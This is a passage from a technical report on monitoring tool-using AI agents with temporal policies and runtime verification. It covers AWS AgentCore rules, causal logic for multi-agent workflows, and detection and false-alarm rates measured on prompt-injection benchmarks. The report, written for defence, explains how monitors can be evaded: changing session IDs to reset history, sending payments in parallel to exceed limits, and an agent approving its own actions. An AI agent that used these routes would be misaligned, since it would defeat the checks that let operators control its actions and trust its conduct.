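formerly within 1h ApproveSale::response{ output.approved: true, input.shares: context.input.shares, input.stock: context.input.stock }

Here "context" refers to the current request, so the approval must be for the same stock and the same number of shares. In the earlier notation, with s for the stock and n for the number, the rule is sell(s, n) → O[0,1h] approved(s, n). The rule needs to check the field output.approved because a "response" event means only that the approval tool returned successfully, which also happens when the manager says no.

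### Why a second permit can loosen a rule

The arrow in that formula is accurate only if no other policy permits share sales. AgentCore refuses a request unless a "permit" policy applies to it and no "forbid" policy does. A request needs only one applicable permit, so adding a second for the same action can only let more requests through.

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) shows how easy this is to get wrong. Five of its seven controls for an agent that trades for a private bank's clients are separate permits for the same trading tool. One requires a market price fetched within the last 30 seconds. Another allows any trade below $25,000 without an adviser's approval. If a bank installed both as printed, the agent could make a $15,000 trade without checking the price, because the second permit would be enough. The post says a request proceeds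 only if all policies permit it, which does not match the documentation. To make each control binding, the bank could write one plain permit for trading and turn the controls into prohibitions, such as "forbid a trade unless a price arrived within the last 30 seconds".

Two of the printed policies also have the wrong condition. One should stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from an adviser, but it does the reverse and permits trades unless there was contact in the last 15 minutes. The other should cap the total value of trades, but it adds up a field from price lookups. AgentCore's LOG_ONLY mode records what a policy would decide without enforcing it. Testing each policy separately in this mode for a few sessions would expose both errors.

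### What a session remembers

Dogwood's temporal conditions cover only events from the current session. The caller chooses a session ID and sends it with each request. AgentCore combines the ID with the user's identity, so two users who send the same ID still have separate histories.

A rate limit therefore applies to each session rather than to each user. In one of the documentation's examples, an agent may make at most three transfers in five minutes, so a caller who opens ten sessions can make thirty. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that this limit is not a security control against a determined caller, who can reset the count by starting a new session. *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* explains that AWS introduced separate rate limits in the gateway at the same time as Dogwood, but a cap on the number of requests would not limit how much money each one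 moves.

A new session starts with an empty history. While the history is empty, R1 and R2 refuse every payment because they require an earlier approval, but R3 accepts payments because it forbids them only soon after untrusted text. An agent that could choose its own session ID could therefore escape R3 by changing the ID, even though the untrusted text would still be in the model's input. To prevent this, software that the agent cannot control should set the ID and keep it unchanged for as long as the model's context lasts.

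AWS's documentation and its private-banking post give different accounts of what happens when a request has no session ID. According to the documentation, the request fails if the company has any temporal policies. According to the post, AgentCore generates a new ID, which would give the request an empty history. A company that relies on rules like R3 should test this before deployment, because an empty history would let the payment through.

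Adding or updating a temporal policy also erases history, because AgentCore ends the open sessions governed by that set of policies. The next request in any of those sessions fails with an error, and the agent has to start a new one. Lost approvals are inconvenient but safe, since someone can approve the action again. It is more dangerous to lose the record of untrusted text, which may still be in the model's context, so the company should clear that context when it starts the new session.

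The documentation also sets three limits:

- 25 temporal policies per policy engine, the component that holds a company's rules
- 3 temporal operators per policy
- 24 hours for the longest time window

R1, R2 and R3 each need only one operator, but R2 has no window. In AgentCore, a standing permission must expire within 24 hours, even if nobody revokes it. No single Dogwood condition in AgentCore can express the earlier fraud rule, which limits withdrawals over 30 days.

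All these windows move with the current time, so "$100 in 24 hours" differs from "$100 per calendar day". With a calendar limit, an agent could spend $100 at 23:55 and another $100 ten minutes later, but the moving window would block the second payment. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add windows tied to fixed clock times, which would suit budgets that reset at midnight.

### Requests, responses and errors

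AgentCore records up to three kinds of event for each tool call.

| Event | When AgentCore records it |
|---|---|
| request | It authorises the call |
| response | The tool returns successfully |
| error | A policy refuses the call, or the tool fails |

When a rule refers to the action the agent is requesting, the history already includes that request. The limit of three transfers therefore forbids a transfer when the count is greater than 3, which refuses the fourth. Writing "at least 3" would refuse the third. The documentation's budget example forbids a transfer once the total reaches $3,000, so the agent can make two transfers of $1,000 but not a third.

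A rule can block every action it is meant to limit if it counts the current action's own request. Suppose a company wants a one-minute pause between transfers and forbids a transfer if there was a transfer request in the last minute. Every transfer would match its own request, so the agent could never make one. The rule has to look for a transfer response instead, because the current transfer has not produced one yet.

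Refused calls never produce a response. If a company forgets to permit the approval tool, AgentCore records each attempted approval as an error, and the rule for share sales refuses every sale. An error event can also mean either that a call was refused or that the tool failed. One documented policy blocks transfers for three minutes after a refused balance lookup, which may be a sign of misuse. As written, the policy would also block transfers after an ordinary failure of the balance tool.

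### Three transfers at once

An agent can send several tool calls without waiting for the first to finish. InfoQ retells an AWS example in which an agent with a $5,000 limit requests three transfers of $2,000 each. One version of the rule adds up responses (completed transfers), and the other adds up requests. The table shows the total that each version compares with the limit, assuming that the first version also adds the amount of the transfer it is checking.

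| Transfer | Responses, one transfer at a time | Responses, all three at once | Requests, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Second | $4,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Third | $6,000, refused | $2,000 | $6,000, refused |

If the agent waits for each transfer to finish, both rules block the third. If it sends all three together, none has completed when the gateway checks them, so the response rule allows all three and the agent moves $6,000. A team that tested the rule only with sequential calls would not notice the problem.

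Counting requests errs in the safer direction. If the bank rejects an authorised transfer, the request still counts towards the limit until it leaves the window, so the agent may temporarily have less to spend than it should.

The request rule also works only if the gateway checks the transfers one after another. If it checked two at the same time, each check might miss the other request. According to AWS's private-banking post, a session can have only one authorisation request in progress at a time, which prevents this within a session. The post therefore recommends keeping sessions short to avoid delays. But shorter sessions also keep less history, so a company with limits or quiet periods has a reason to use longer sessions and accept some delay.

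The same problem affects single-use approvals. The documentation's rule permits a transfer if no transfer has *completed* since the last approval. After one approval, an agent could request two transfers at once, and the rule would permit both because neither has completed. AWS advises callers to wait for each response before sending a request that depends on it, but an agent following an attacker's instructions may not wait.

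Giving each approval its own identifier solves this if the transfer tool requires the identifier as an input. One policy forbids a transfer unless its identifier matches a recent approval, and another forbids it if more than one transfer request in the window has the same identifier. The count includes the current request, so the second policy allows the first request but blocks a second, even if the first is still in progress.

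### What the history costs

AWS acknowledges three drawbacks of temporal policies, according to InfoQ. The monitor has to store events, checking a request can take longer as the log grows, and Cedar's automated analysis does not work on temporal conditions.

Not every rule needs more resources to check as the log grows. The earlier calculations showed that a monitor for "an approval in the last hour" needs only one timestamp for each combination of stock and number of shares. AgentCore deletes events older than 24 hours, but a busy session can still produce many events in a day. AWS publishes a metric, TemporalLatency, that shows how long the temporal checks take.

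Losing the analysis is a more serious drawback for a company with many policies. Cedar's tools use logic to check properties over every possible request, such as whether one policy already permits everything another does. Testing covers only the cases somebody thought of. Such a tool could help find mistakes like the trading agent's overlapping permits.

In December 2026, AWS offered a preview of Greenlight, a service in which a language model drafts policies and automated reasoning flags conflicts between them. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that Greenlight can send approved policies to AgentCore, but does not specify whether the analysis covers temporal conditions. Before a team accepts a change, Greenlight shows which recorded calls the new policy would have blocked. This is useful evidence about past runs, but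 an attack may produce a new sequence of calls.

Companies can also run Dogwood outside AgentCore, but the interpreter that AWS released in August is only for exploring and testing the language. According to InfoQ, a production system would also need features such as trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers' histories.

### Actions that bypass the gateway

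AgentCore's gateway cannot check actions that do not pass through it, such as commands that an agent runs directly on a computer.

AWS later released Strands Box, which tries to close this gap for agents on a developer's own computer. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes how the operating system confines the agent so that its actions must pass through one of four checkpoints, which cover shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic. All four add to a single event history, so a rule can forbid network requests after the agent reads customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script.

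However, if a developer gives the agent direct access to a file in the configuration, reading that file produces no event, so the rule against sending customer data would not take that read into account. Marc Brooker of AWS also acknowledges that the interpreters and network components add a lot of code that has to be correct, and that a bug there could let an agent bypass the policy.

### Clocks and silence

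A time window is only as accurate as the timestamps it uses. The 30-second price rule measures the time since the lookup finished, which may differ from the age of the price. If the market-data service returns a stored price from five minutes ago, the rule accepts it as long as the lookup finished within the last 30 seconds. The monitor can check the price's age only if the service reports when the price was current.

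Clocks on different computers may also disagree. Suppose a price service timestamps its prices with a clock that runs 20 seconds ahead of the monitor's. A price that is 45 seconds old then appears to be 25 seconds old and passes the 30-second rule. If the clocks can differ by up to 20 seconds in either direction, a safe rule would require an apparent age of at most 10 seconds. A quiet period needs the opposite correction, because untrusted text might appear older than it is. To guarantee 30 quiet seconds, the monitor has to check the last 50 seconds, as well as any events timestamped up to 20 seconds in the future. Having one computer timestamp every event as it arrives avoids the disagreement between clocks, but events may still be delayed before they reach that computer.

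Dogwood evaluates its policies when a request arrives. This is enough for a rule that removes trading rights after 15 minutes without an adviser, because the agent's rights matter only when it next tries to trade. An alarm about a missing receipt needs more, because if the agent pays at 10:00 and then stops, no request arrives to trigger a check. Something outside the rule has to trigger it, as with the late breach notification in the discussion of enforcement. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to support requirements that something must eventually happen.

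Even with a timer, a monitor can establish only that no receipt has reached it. The receipt may be on its way, or the program that records receipts may have crashed. If the receipt is due by 10:10 and records can take up to two minutes to arrive, the monitor should wait until 10:12 before reporting a violation. If nobody knows the maximum delay, the monitor cannot safely report a violation.

If the recording program sends a numbered message every 30 seconds, the monitor can check that the program is still running and that no messages are missing. When these messages stop, the monitor should give the verdict "undecided" on the receipt and raise a separate alarm about the recorder. A second program has to watch the monitor in the same way, because a crashed monitor can't raise alarms.

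### Agents that learn of events at different times

Within a session, a gateway can record all events in one order. Agents that run on different computers and send each other messages have no such shared record, so one agent may make a decision before it receives any message about an event that another agent has already logged.

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, first published May 2026) defines rules in terms of the information that can have reached an agent. One event is in the causal past of another if a chain of links leads from the first to the second. Each link connects either two successive events of the same agent or the sending of a message to its receipt. The formula @A(φ) means that φ was true at agent A's latest event in the causal past of the current event.

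The paper's main example has a TestRunner that tests a software change, an Orchestrator that proposes adding it to the product, and a Committer that decides whether to do so. If we leave out the security check and the check that the results concern the right version, the Committer's rule is @TestRunner(¬failed S passed). It requires the tests to have passed and not failed since, as far as the Committer can know. The agents send three messages: a pass, a failure and a proposal. The table lists the events in the order they happen.

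| Step | Event | TestRunner events known to the Committer | The Committer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tests pass | 0 | false |
| 2 | TestRunner sends the pass | 0 | false |
| 3 | Committer receives the pass | 2 | true |
| 4 | A further test fails | 2 | true |
| 5 | TestRunner sends the failure | 2 | true |
| 6 | Orchestrator sends the proposal | 2 | true |
| 7 | Committer receives the proposal | 2 | true |
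| 8 | Committer decides to accept the change | 2 | true |
| 9 | Committer receives the failure | 4 | false |

A monitor with a complete log in time order would block the change at step 8, because the test failed at step 4. The Committer has not yet received the failure message, so it follows its rule correctly but accepts a change that failed a test.

The Committer could reduce this risk by requesting the TestRunner's current status and waiting for the reply. Any failure before the reply would then be in the Committer's causal past. But another test could fail just after the reply, so the company also has to decide when testing is finished.

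To evaluate such rules, each agent keeps a vector clock, which is a list of how many events it knows about from each agent. It also stores the latest values it knows for the formulas and variables that the rules use, and it attaches the clock and these values to every message. The receiver compares the counts and copies only the information that is newer than its own, so an old message that arrives late cannot overwrite more recent information.

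The paper's main theorem shows that, at every event, the value an agent's monitor computes for a rule equals the rule's value according to the logic, even if messages arrive out of order. Bollig checked the proof in Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. The Lean version covers the algorithm but not the Python code, and it assumes that every message arrives with the information its sender attached. If the TestRunner's operator instead telephones the Committer's operator about a failure, the monitor has no record of the connection.

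It is easy to put "since" in the wrong place in formulas of this kind. Suppose the tests pass, fail and then start running again, and the Committer receives messages from the TestRunner only after the pass and after the restart. The rule @TestRunner(¬failed S passed) is false, because the TestRunner evaluates the since-clause over its own history, which includes the failure. The rule (¬@TestRunner(failed)) S (@TestRunner(passed)) is true, because the Committer evaluates it over its own history and received no message between the failure and the restart.

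GPT-6 Astra made this kind of mistake in one of three attempts at a task that required "since". It found the error with its own tests and corrected it. All three final programs gave the right result on all 27 test histories. Three attempts at one small task are too few to estimate how often such errors would remain in the final program.

Another mistake is to write ¬@TestRunner(failed) as the whole rule. If the Committer has never received a message from the TestRunner, @TestRunner(failed) is false, so the rule is true and the Committer accepts an untested change. The paper's rule avoids this by requiring a pass.

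Causal Past Logic has the operators "previous" and "since" but no time windows. A designer can store the time of an approval in a variable and compare it with the current time, but the comparison depends on the clocks of two computers.

For the full code-review rule with four agents, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The added data grows with the number of agents. In a synthetic test with 16 conditions, it rose from 1.1 kilobytes per message with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32. This overhead is small for agents that exchange long texts, but could matter for devices that send many short messages.

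## Measuring a monitor and judging a claim of assurance

A monitor can operate without faults and still miss attacks or raise alarms on ordinary work. To measure how often it does either, a team needs a set of runs in which an attack succeeded and a set of harmless runs. The detection rate is the share of runs in the first set on which the monitor raises at least one alarm, and the benign firing rate is the same share for the second set. Neither rate is enough by itself, because a monitor that raises an alarm on every run detects every attack.

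### Five rules on recorded runs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, published in October 2026 by several of the researchers behind the medical-evacuation simulations, replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly without running any agent or language model. A program classified the recorded tool calls by keywords in their names. A call with "delete" in its name counted as destructive, and one with "approve" counted as an approval. The study then applied the five general rules described earlier, each requiring an approval before one class of risky action. The approval could come at any earlier point in the run, so no alarm resulted from too short a time window.

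The runs came from three benchmarks. AgentDojo plants an attacker's instructions in material that the agent reads, such as emails, and records whether the attack succeeded. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of calls that look harmless until the last one. R-Judge contains 571 agent records that people labelled safe or unsafe.

| Benchmark | Harmful runs with an alarm | Harmless runs with an alarm |
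|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the benchmark |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The study had only 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, so the 95% interval for how often the rules fire on such runs is wide, from 22.0% to 37.8%. The study concludes that the rules could select runs for human review but are too imprecise to block actions.

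The AgentDojo figures come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which carried out the attacker's goal in 28.9% of attacked runs. Newer models seem to resist these attacks better. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), neither Fable 5 nor Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attacker's goal in any of 20 attacked banking runs without a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, although newly generated attacks reached 13.2% on banking tasks. The 70.1% figure therefore comes from attacks that worked on an older model, and attacks that work on current models may use different actions. Across the 22 models with undefended recordings, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and benign firing from 16.7% to 34.8%.

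An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes in time. In 52.4% of the successful GPT-4o attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. The first figure probably overstates how often the warning was useful, because the rules fire on any risky action without an approval, so an early alarm may concern a payment or email that the user had asked for.

On STAC, most misses involve final actions outside the five classes, such as changes to a calendar, but at least one has another cause. In chain 395, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and deletes the record. The monitor accepted the deletion because the tool's name contains "confirm", although the labels don't show who, if anyone, confirmed the deletion. On R-Judge, detection was low mainly because the harm is often in what the agent wrote, such as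 unsafe advice, which the name of a tool call doesn't reveal.

### Why the rules became checks of action type

AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the five rules flag every risky action in them. A list of forbidden tool names would have given the same results.

The rules fired at very different rates across AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, mostly because some kinds of task use risky tools more often than others. In banking, where both attackers and ordinary users want to move money, the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In travel, where few tasks involve paying or sending anything, they fired on 16.5% and 11.1%.

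The next table shows how many recordings contain the information that more precise rules would need.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Payee or recipient | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Timestamps | none | none | none |
| State before and after the action | none | none | none |

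An approval field alone would not help with AgentDojo, because its users never get a turn to approve anything. The study also searched 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark also used to test Agent-C. The customer speaks about seven times per run, and the agent's instructions require it to ask before changing anything. The customer gave explicit permission before a change in 1,039 runs (52.5%), compared with 3 of 483 chains in STAC. Approvals are therefore common in recordings where someone is present to give them. However, τ-bench has no attack labels, so the study could not measure detection on it. A benchmark with τ-bench's conversations and AgentDojo's attacks would allow a real test of approval rules.

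### What more precise rules and labels changed

For banking, the study also tested a rule that fires only if the payee has not appeared earlier in the run as the sender or recipient of a payment. This reduced benign firing from 44.0% to 24.0% (11 to 6 of 25 runs) and detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email recipients reduced benign firing from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

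Because 25 runs is a small sample, the study pooled 700 harmless banking runs from all the models. The payee condition removed the alarm from 75 of them, a reduction of nearly 11 percentage points. It could not have added any, because a payment to an unknown payee is still a payment, so the narrower rule fires only when the general one does. When the payee and email conditions replaced the corresponding general rules in the full set of five, the share of harmless banking and workspace runs that raised an alarm fell from 40.8% to 32.4%, while detection fell only from 80.6% to 79.6%.

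A benign firing rate doesn't show how many tasks would fail if the monitor blocked actions, because the agent can't try something else in the replay. The live test in *aiAuthZ* gives a rough idea of the effect of blocking. When the system allowed payments only to known payees, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models.

Recorded history can itself be tampered with, and tying each piece of data to its source closed the one case that the study tested.

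The study checked its keyword labels against 54 tool names labelled by hand and found 47 (87.0%) correct. A more damaging error in an earlier version was to treat "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, even when it appeared inside "slack". In AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack, 595 calls to tools such as invite_user_to_slack therefore counted as approvals and suppressed every later alarm in the same run. Correcting this and a related error about read-only tools raised overall detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

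When the study replaced the keyword labels with more accurate hand-made ones, detection rose to 79.9%, but the rate of false alarms (benign firing) also rose, to 43.9%. This happened because the new labels identified more risky actions and the recordings still had no approvals for those actions.

### Timed rules and twelve fields

The recordings had no timestamps, so they could not be used to test any rule with a clock window. For the timed rules described earlier, on consent, repeated actuations and authorisation, the study used logs written for the purpose. MonPoly accepted or rejected the same action depending only on how much time had passed. Every verdict matched its label on 1,400 generated traces, which covered these rules and four others.

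That perfect score shows that MonPoly evaluates the formulas correctly. It doesn't measure how many attacks the formulas would catch, because the study generated the traces from the same policies. The consent rule passed despite the error discussed earlier at the edge of its time window.

To allow better tests, the study proposes recording twelve fields for each event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source of the data, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after and trust domain (which part of the system the event came from). The software around an agent has most of this information when it executes a call, so recording it should add little overhead. The records would help companies as well as benchmark designers, since a company cannot evaluate a new rule on old logs that lack the fields the rule needs.

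### How many alarms are true

The share of alarms that are true depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 1% of a company's runs contain a successful attack and the five general rules perform as they did on AgentDojo. Of 10,000 runs, 100 contain an attack. The monitor flags about 70 of these, along with about 2,900 of the 9,900 harmless runs, so about 2.4% of the flagged runs contain an attack. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flagged run, finding those 70 attacks takes almost 250 hours.

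In general, if a share π of runs contain attacks, d is the detection rate and b is the benign firing rate, the share of flagged runs that are attacks (the precision) is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)b).

Replacing the 29.3% benign firing rate with the two ends of its interval gives a precision between 1.8% and 3.1%. The next table applies the formula to the study's other results and to a hypothetical monitor with far fewer false alarms.

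| Monitor | Detection | Benign firing | Precision if 1% are attacks | Precision if 10% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rules, AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% | 2.4% | 21.0% |
| Five rules with hand-made labels | 79.9% | 43.9% | 1.8% | 16.8% |
| General payment rule, banking | 79.2% | 44.0% | 1.8% | 16.7% |
| Payment rule with known payees, banking | 70.0% | 24.0% | 2.9% | 24.5% |
| Five rules, R-Judge | 23.6% | 16.3% | 1.4% | 13.9% |
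| Hypothetical monitor | 70% | 0.7% | 50% | 92% |

At a 1% attack rate, the rule's firing rate on benign activity has to fall to about 0.7% before half the alarms are true. Binding the payee improves the rule but leaves that rate far above 0.7%.

A benchmark can hide this problem by containing too many attacks. If we pool the 1,931 successful GPT-4o attacks with the 123 harmless runs, 97.4% of the flagged runs are attacks, even though the monitor and its error rates are unchanged. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their detectors would rank a random attack above a random harmless run 87.9% of the time, but at a 2% attack rate, only 7.6% of its alarms would be true. Changing the proportion of harmless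 runs that resemble attacks moved that figure between 3.9% and 11.7%.

The same arithmetic applies to detectors of ordinary failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that finds 63.2% of failed runs at a 10% false-positive rate. Its precision would be 25% if one run in twenty failed, and 6% if one in a hundred did.

The overall false-alarm rate also depends on the number of rules in the library. On the harmless AgentDojo runs, no single rule fired on more than 13.0% of runs, but at least one of the five fired on 29.3%. A team that approves rules one at a time, each with an acceptable false-alarm rate, can therefore end up with a library that raises too many false alarms.

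### What a run of zeros shows

A company may report that its agent completed 1,000 test runs without a violation. If the true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.3%. For n runs without a violation, the bound is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 runs without a violation.

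Small tests give very weak bounds. Kekatos and colleagues blocked all nine attacks in a hand-written set, but their interval for the true miss rate extends to 29.9%. For the newer models tested in *aiAuthZ*, 0 successes in 20 runs is compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the 1,000 runs consist of 50 tasks repeated 20 times, and the agent behaves the same way at every repetition, there are only 50 independent observations and the bound is 5.8%. The formula also assumes that the monitor catches every violation. If it catches 70% of them, 1,000 runs without an alarm give a bound of about 0.43%.

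Even a large number of independent runs supports a claim only about runs of the same kind. A new model version, a new tool or an attacker who adapts can change the violation rate. In an extreme case, Abbasi and colleagues found that no detector trained on another benchmark ranked AgentDojo runs better than chance, although a detector of the same design was nearly perfect when trained on AgentDojo itself. Temporal rules need no training, but keyword labels that suit one company's tool names may also fail at another company.

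When a defence blocks every attack in a test, how it did so affects how well that result is likely to carry over to other conditions. Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, compared two defences that both blocked every attack on a set of test tasks. One required a confirmation recorded by the platform and restricted the arguments of each call. The other added a keyword filter and a warning in the prompt, and it also blocked all 20 harmless tasks. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, 0.5% of attacks succeeded against the first defence and 1.9% against the second, a difference too small to establish which is safer there. All three attacks that got past the first defence changed a password, an action its rules did not properly cover. An engineer can find and close that kind of gap. If a defence instead relies on the model refusing attacks, a model update may let attacks through even if the company's code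 stays the same.

### Checks before deployment

Test runs can show how often a monitor fires, but some errors produce no alarms at all. The following checks look for them.

**Non-vacuity.** A rule holds vacuously when it holds only because its trigger never occurs, as with the earlier rule about disabling protections. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) tests for this with an altered formula stating that the trigger never occurs. A trace that satisfies the altered formula does not test the original rule. For R1, this removes every trace without a payment. The team should also check that some payments have a recent approval and some do not.

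*Bounded Loops* (2026) traces automatic checks of this kind in model checking back to 2001, and notes that nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written checks in most agent software. Yin found such an error, which no alarm or error message had revealed, in the first defence described above. Its list of permitted recipients never applied to AgentDojo's emails, because the defence looked for a field named "recipient" and the email tool's field was named "recipients".

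**Seeded violations.** The team should deliberately break the rule and confirm that the monitor reports it. For R1, this means attempting an unapproved payment through every tool that can move money. Kekatos and colleagues found that three tools in their simulation could place a record in a forbidden location without passing the relevant check, so they added a test that tries every such tool. They also found that the agent could issue the authorisation its own rule required, and changed the monitor to accept authorisations only from someone else. A test for R1 should therefore include an approval issued by the agent and confirm that the monitor does not count it.

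Generated tests can find errors that their designers did not anticipate. When Kekatos and colleagues varied their scenarios at random, the monitor refused all 33 harmless requests of one kind. Two parts of the program were looking up the same authorisation under different names. The hand-written tests had missed this error because they never included a valid authorisation in that situation.

**Altered formulas.** Test traces can be checked by altering a formula slightly and running both versions on them. If every trace gives the same result for both, the tests are too weak. The table shows the results for R1 and its altered versions on the eight-event trace, which has an approval at event 1 and payments at events 3, 6 and 8.

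| Altered version of R1 | Does the eight-event trace expose the change? | A trace that does |
|---|---|---|
| pay → O≤2 approve | no | approve, idle, idle, pay |
| pay → O≤4 approve | no | approve, idle, idle, idle, pay |
| pay → Y O≤2 approve | no | a first event that is both a payment and an approval |
| pay → O approve | yes, at event 6 | – |
| pay → H≤3 approve | yes, at event 3 | – |

The example trace is enough to explain R1, but it would not reveal a window that is one step too short or too long.

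A team can also test a monitor by altering the traces. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* did this 780 times, for example by moving an approval across the edge of a window or inserting an irrelevant event, and MonPoly gave the expected verdict every time. The expected verdict after an insertion depends on the window's unit. An irrelevant event should not change the verdict if the window is measured in hours, but R1's window is measured in events, so an extra one can push the approval out of range.

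Running the same formula on a second monitoring tool can expose errors in either tool or in the conversion between them. In the replay study, MonPoly, its formally verified version, the independently developed DejaVu and the study's own program all flagged the same 347 STAC chains. Kekatos and colleagues used DejaVu in their medical-evacuation simulations and found that their export program was putting events in the wrong place. A second tool cannot detect wrong labels if it reads the same ones, so all four tools in the replay study would have accepted "slack" as an approval.

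**Log-only operation.** The last check is to run the monitor on real traffic without blocking anything. This measures the benign firing rate on the company's own tasks, much more precisely than a small benchmark can. If 10,000 independent runs gave a rate near 29.3%, the 95% interval would be about 2 points wide, compared with 16 points for the 123 AgentDojo runs. Because attacks are rare, the overall alarm rate is a good estimate of the benign firing rate even before anyone has labelled the runs. For the same reason, log-only operation provides little evidence about detection, so measuring detection still requires seeded or recorded attacks.

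The company may want an automatic warning if alarms become too frequent, say on more than 5% of the last 1,000 runs. Like the rate limits discussed earlier, this condition is easier to write in a stream language or a logic with aggregation, as *SoK* notes.

Log-only operation also cannot show how the agent will react to refusals. Dantas and colleagues cite a τ-bench study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. But this is only one study, and Agent-C increased the share of tasks completed within the rules on the same benchmark. Before turning on blocking for all runs, a team should therefore try it on a small share of them and count the tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule.

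### How to state the guarantee

"Our agent cannot make unapproved payments" is too vague to check. A usable statement must specify the rule, its window, the events the company trusts, the scope and what the monitor can do about a violation. The example below does this for R1, for a company whose payments agent works through a gateway.

| Part | Entry for R1 |
|---|---|
| Rule | Always (pay → O≤3 approve). The approval need not match the payee or amount, and one approval can cover several payments. |
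| Window | The payment and the three events before it. An event is one permitted tool call or one entry from the approval system. Refused calls do not count. |
| Trusted events | "Approve" means an entry that the approval system attributes to a manager. "Pay" means a call to any tool on the company's list of payment tools. |
| Scope | Payments made through the gateway, within one session. Payments by any other route are outside the guarantee. |
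| Enforcement power | The gateway checks each payment before it reaches the bank, one at a time, and refuses it if R1 is false or the monitor gives no verdict. |

As a statement, this becomes:

> Within a session, the gateway forwards a call to a listed payment tool only if the approval system recorded a manager's approval among the three preceding events. This assumes that the approval system identifies managers correctly, that the list includes every payment tool on the gateway, and that the gateway and monitor work as designed. It does not ensure that the manager approved this payee or this amount.

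After reading the last sentence, the company may decide to replace R1 with the rule that binds the payee and amount. It would then have to change both the first row and the statement.

The other entries affect the wording just as much. In log-only mode, the company can claim only that the monitor records unapproved payments, because the money still leaves the account. If a classifier identifies approvals in managers' emails, the claim should say "labelled a message as a manager's approval" instead of "recorded a manager's approval". The company should also report the classifier's error rate over a whole window, the messages used in the test and the test date.
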